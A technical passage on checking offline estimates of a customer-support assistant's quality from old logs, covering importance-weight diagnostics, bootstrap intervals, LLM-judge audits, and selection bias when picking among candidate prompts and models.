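The third check looks at how quickly the largest weights grow. If $W_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge W_{(k)}$ are the $k$ largest weights, the Hill index $\hat\alpha$ is given by

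$$\frac1{\hat\alpha}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{W_{(j)}}{W_{(k)}}.$$

For weights of 30, 18, 12, 9 and 6, the logarithms average 0.76 and the index is 1.3. In practice, $k$ would be 1% to 5% of the sessions. A lower index means a heavier tail, and an index below 2 would mean infinite variance if the tail continued in the same way. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) simulated weights with infinite variance and found large jumps in the plain estimate even with 100,000 draws.

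Landesberg and Narayan advise against drawing conclusions from the logs if the index is below 1. Their raw weights had an index of 1.08 for the copy of the logging policy and between 0.13 and 0.56 for the other three policies. An index below 1 would imply an infinite average, which correct weights cannot have, so either the probabilities were wrong or the sample was too small to show where the tail ends.

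### Whether the old version writes what the new one would

The fourth check, target-typicality coverage, is the share of logged replies that are typical of the new version. Landesberg and Narayan compute it in three steps:

1. Score the new version's own replies under the new version, and take the average negative log-probability per token of each reply.
2. Find the value that 90% of these replies stay below.
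3. Count the share of logged replies that stay below the same value.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only if the share is at least 70%. They set this threshold for samples of about 5,000 and differences of about 0.02, using one benchmark of single replies. Only the copy of the old policy passed. The threshold doesn't follow from the coverage factor in their bound, since a drop from 90% to 70% raises the minimum standard error by only 13%. There is no established threshold for whole sessions.

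The check can also pass when it shouldn't. A reply that approves a refund may differ from one that refuses it by a single token. In a long reply, that token hardly changes the average, even if the new version would almost never write it.

### Clipping limits and a trial run

For the fifth check, the company recomputes the estimate with several clipping limits. If the estimate changes a lot, a few sessions determine the result. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* used a related test. It clipped the weights at 10 and required the doubly robust value to be within 0.02 of the model-only value. The gap was 0.055 with one definition of the outcome and 0.007 with another that adjusted for confounding.

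Agreement of this kind can be misleading, because a tight limit shrinks the correction and so brings the two values closer together. The company should therefore list the share left to the judge beside each estimate. When the correction uses human ratings, clear disagreement may simply mean that the judge is biased and the correction is working. Landesberg and Narayan's default rules would still flag the doubly robust estimate if the interval for its correction excluded zero.

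The number of clipped ratios is a poor indicator of overlap. Lee et al. clipped 89% of the per-step ratios for the language model and under 1% for a random policy, but the random policy had the lower effective sample size, at 1.0.

The sixth check is a trial run on a version whose average rating the company already knows. The simplest choice is the old version, with its probabilities recomputed. If the company divides the saved probabilities by themselves, every weight is 1 and the test is worthless. A past release is a more demanding test, because it also involves the simulator and the judge. But if that release changed only a few words of the prompt, passing the test is weak evidence that the estimate will be accurate for a new model. The company should pick a release whose effective sample size was about as low as the new version's.

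### Building a confidence interval

An interval should reflect every source of chance in the estimate. These include which customers appear in the log, which of their ratings the calibrator learned from, and which sessions the simulator happened to generate. The bootstrap can cover all three by repeating the analysis on resampled data:

1. Draw as many customers as the log contains, with replacement. Take all of each customer's logged sessions and the generated sessions that start from their first messages.
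2. Refit the calibrator, along with any weights or rating probabilities that were estimated from data. Keep all copies of a customer in the same part for cross-fitting.
3. Recompute the whole estimate.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling customers instead of sessions matters when a customer has more than one session. Ozolcer and Bae resampled sessions, although their 23 sessions came from only seven users. Differences between users explained 1.6% of the variance in ratings, but with 40 ratings per user, even this raises the variance of the average by about 60% compared with independent ratings. Resampling sessions captures only part of that increase.

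Refitting the calibrator matters even more. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows, for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts, that once the number of judged items is very large, the width of the interval depends only on the calibration sample in that 2025 paper. Landesberg and Narayan measured what happens when an interval ignores the calibrator's uncertainty. The table shows how often 95% intervals around calibrated judge scores contained GPT-5's average:

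| Share of replies with a GPT-5 score | Calibrator treated as exact | Jackknife | Bootstrap with refitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

The jackknife refits the calibrator several times, leaving out a different part of the labelled data each time, and adds the resulting variance to the interval. The bootstrap version also adds the average held-out residual to the estimate, which removes a bias that the jackknife leaves. Across sample sizes, coverage ranged from 15% to 52% for the first method, 70% to 89% for the jackknife and 93% to 99% for the bootstrap.

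These results cover only single replies and exclude the unhelpful policy, for which calibration failed. They also come from judge scores with an unweighted correction, so they provide no evidence about intervals when importance weights vary widely.

High coverage isn't enough if the intervals are too wide. In the same study, self-normalised weighting had 98% coverage, but its intervals spanned most of the scale. The interval also doesn't account for the simulator's bias, because every resample uses the same simulator. When the company compares two new versions, it should use the same draw of customers for both, much as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) resamples matched items when comparing two models.

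### Why an interval can be narrow and wrong

The bootstrap can't help if a log contains none of the most heavily weighted sessions, because it only redraws sessions that are in the log. The warning signs of such a log can be fainter than in the earlier example. Suppose that one session in 5,000 under the old version has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 0.8. The rare sessions make up 20% of the new version's sessions, and the judge scores them 0.25 too high, which makes the judge-only estimate 0.05 too high. A log of 2,000 rated sessions has a 67% chance of containing none of these rare sessions.

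If none appears, all 2,000 weights equal 0.8. The effective sample size is then 2,000, the largest weights look unproblematic, and moderate clipping changes nothing. With a residual variance of 0.168, the correction has a standard error of 0.007, so the company reports an interval of about ±0.014 around an estimate that is wrong by 0.05. Among the checks on the weights, only their average, 0.8, reveals the problem. In an example in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020), the average weight, the effective sample size and the interval width all indicated a problem, but here the effective sample size and interval width look excellent.

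*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. For any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it by a sample size that doesn't depend on how far apart the sampling and target distributions are. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same failure for rare events, where the estimate can be far too low even when the observed weights are moderate. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that, with plain weighting, a sample that misses the heavy weights pulls the estimate towards zero.

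*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that the bootstrap is valid for the direct method if there is enough data and coverage, but notes that these conditions often fail in practice. In its experiments, the doubly robust intervals were so poor that the researchers left them out of the plot.

### Auditing the new version

An audit avoids the weights by collecting human ratings of the new version's own sessions. The company tests whether the average residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan use an ordinary t-test and recommend 50 to 200 ratings per policy. To detect a bias of $b$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the audit needs about

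$$m=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_R^2}{b^2}$$

rated sessions. With the residual variance of 0.168 from the thumbs example:

| Rated sessions | Smallest bias detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 530 | 0.05 |
| 3,300 | 0.02 |

An audit of 100 sessions can therefore easily miss a bias that would change the decision. Landesberg and Narayan's test caught the unhelpful policy, but that policy's average residual was −0.31, large enough to detect with about 14 ratings at this residual variance. In their more realistic test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini scored its own answers and the average residual was −0.065. Detecting a bias of that size in customer ratings would take about 310 sessions.

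Very small audits need special care. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items and reports no statistics below 15 human labels. Arawjo also found that a judge's high agreement with people doesn't prevent false findings, and that for many agreement measures the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect.

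The company should report the interval for the average residual along with the test result. Suppose 530 ratings give an average residual of 0.03, with an interval from about −0.005 to 0.065. The judge passes the test because the interval includes zero, but a bias of 0.06 remains plausible. If the company can tolerate a bias of up to 0.05, it should require the whole interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

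The ratings have to come from the new version's sessions, because a judge's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler shows this with two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen 2.5 7B than for Gemma 3 12B, scoring 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A correction that assumed equal error rates for both models could here give a confident answer with the wrong sign.

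If the audit finds a bias, the company can add the average residual to the judge's average. This correction is enough for estimating the policy value, which is a mean, if the audited sessions are a random sample of the new version's sessions with real customers. Landesberg and Narayan advise against it by default because it corrects only the mean and leaves errors about particular kinds of session.

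### Live users or annotators

Annotators can rate simulated sessions before release, but this audit checks only the judge's ratings. In the order-number example, if annotators rated the simulated sessions exactly as customers would, their average would be 0.70. The judge's average is 0.78, so the audit would reveal the judge's error of 0.08. The true value is 0.62, so the simulator adds another 0.08 of error, which the audit would not reveal. Real annotators may also value different things than customers do.

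A live audit collects ratings from real customers, which the company can use to estimate the policy value directly, without the old logs. The company can also measure the simulator's error by comparing the judge's scores for live and simulated sessions. However, some customers have to use an untested version. If only 20% of them leave a rating, the company needs about 2,650 live sessions to get 530 ratings, and it still has to correct for who chooses to rate.

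### Two decisions

Suppose the company now has 8,000 rated sessions with the old version, whose average rating is 0.62. It is considering a rewritten prompt and a new model:

| | Rewritten prompt | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective sample size | 2,400 | 9 |
| Judge-only estimate | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Correction | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Standard error of the correction | 0.008 | 0.14 |
| Doubly robust estimate | 0.66 ± 0.016 | 0.77 ± 0.27 |

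For the new prompt, the correction is about six times its standard error, so the judge's estimate is almost certainly too high. If the other checks look good, the company should report 0.66 ± 0.016. Noise from 10,000 generated sessions would widen this only to ±0.017. The new prompt still appears better than the old one, but by 0.04 rather than the 0.09 the judge estimated. Even if the errors of the two averages were unrelated, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.02. A gradual release is reasonable, and the company can use the first live ratings to check the simulator, whose bias the interval doesn't include.

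The new model's correction of −0.01 has a standard error of 0.14, so the data are compatible with a correction anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.26, and the small estimate doesn't confirm that the judge is accurate. By the crossover rule, the judge-only estimate of 0.78 is the better single guess if the judge's bias is below 0.14, but the company can't tell from the logs whether it is. The company has no reliable evidence that the new model is better than the old version.

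Distinguishing 0.78 from 0.62 requires a small live trial with random assignment. If ratings have a variance of 0.24, 200 ratings of the new model give an interval of about ±0.07, which is narrow enough. Matching that precision with the old logs would take about 124,000 rated sessions at the observed overlap. That figure is uncertain because it is based on an effective sample size of 9, which depends on a handful of sessions.

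If the company expects to evaluate many versions, it can also make future logs more useful by having the assistant choose randomly among acceptable options more often. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* reports that a redesigned system with better-informed exploration produced more useful offline estimates.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

When the company picks the candidate with the highest estimate, that estimate also tends to be too high. Suppose ten prompts all have a true value of 0.66, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.008. The highest estimate will average about 0.67. The problem is worse if one estimate is much noisier than the others. If one of the ten candidates is instead a new model with the same true value but a standard error of 0.14, it will come first nearly half the time, and when it does, its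 estimate will be about 0.12 too high on average.

The company can choose the winner using half of its customers and estimate the winner's value using the other half. This removes the inflation from sampling noise but increases the standard error by about 40%. Landesberg and Narayan also recommend deciding in advance which comparisons matter and correcting for the number of tests.

Splitting the customers doesn't help if the winning prompt scores well because of the judge's errors. If the judge overrates long apologies, for example, a prompt that wins by producing them will win in both halves. Weighted residuals can reveal this only if the old version wrote enough similar apologies, so human raters need to audit the winning prompt's own sessions.
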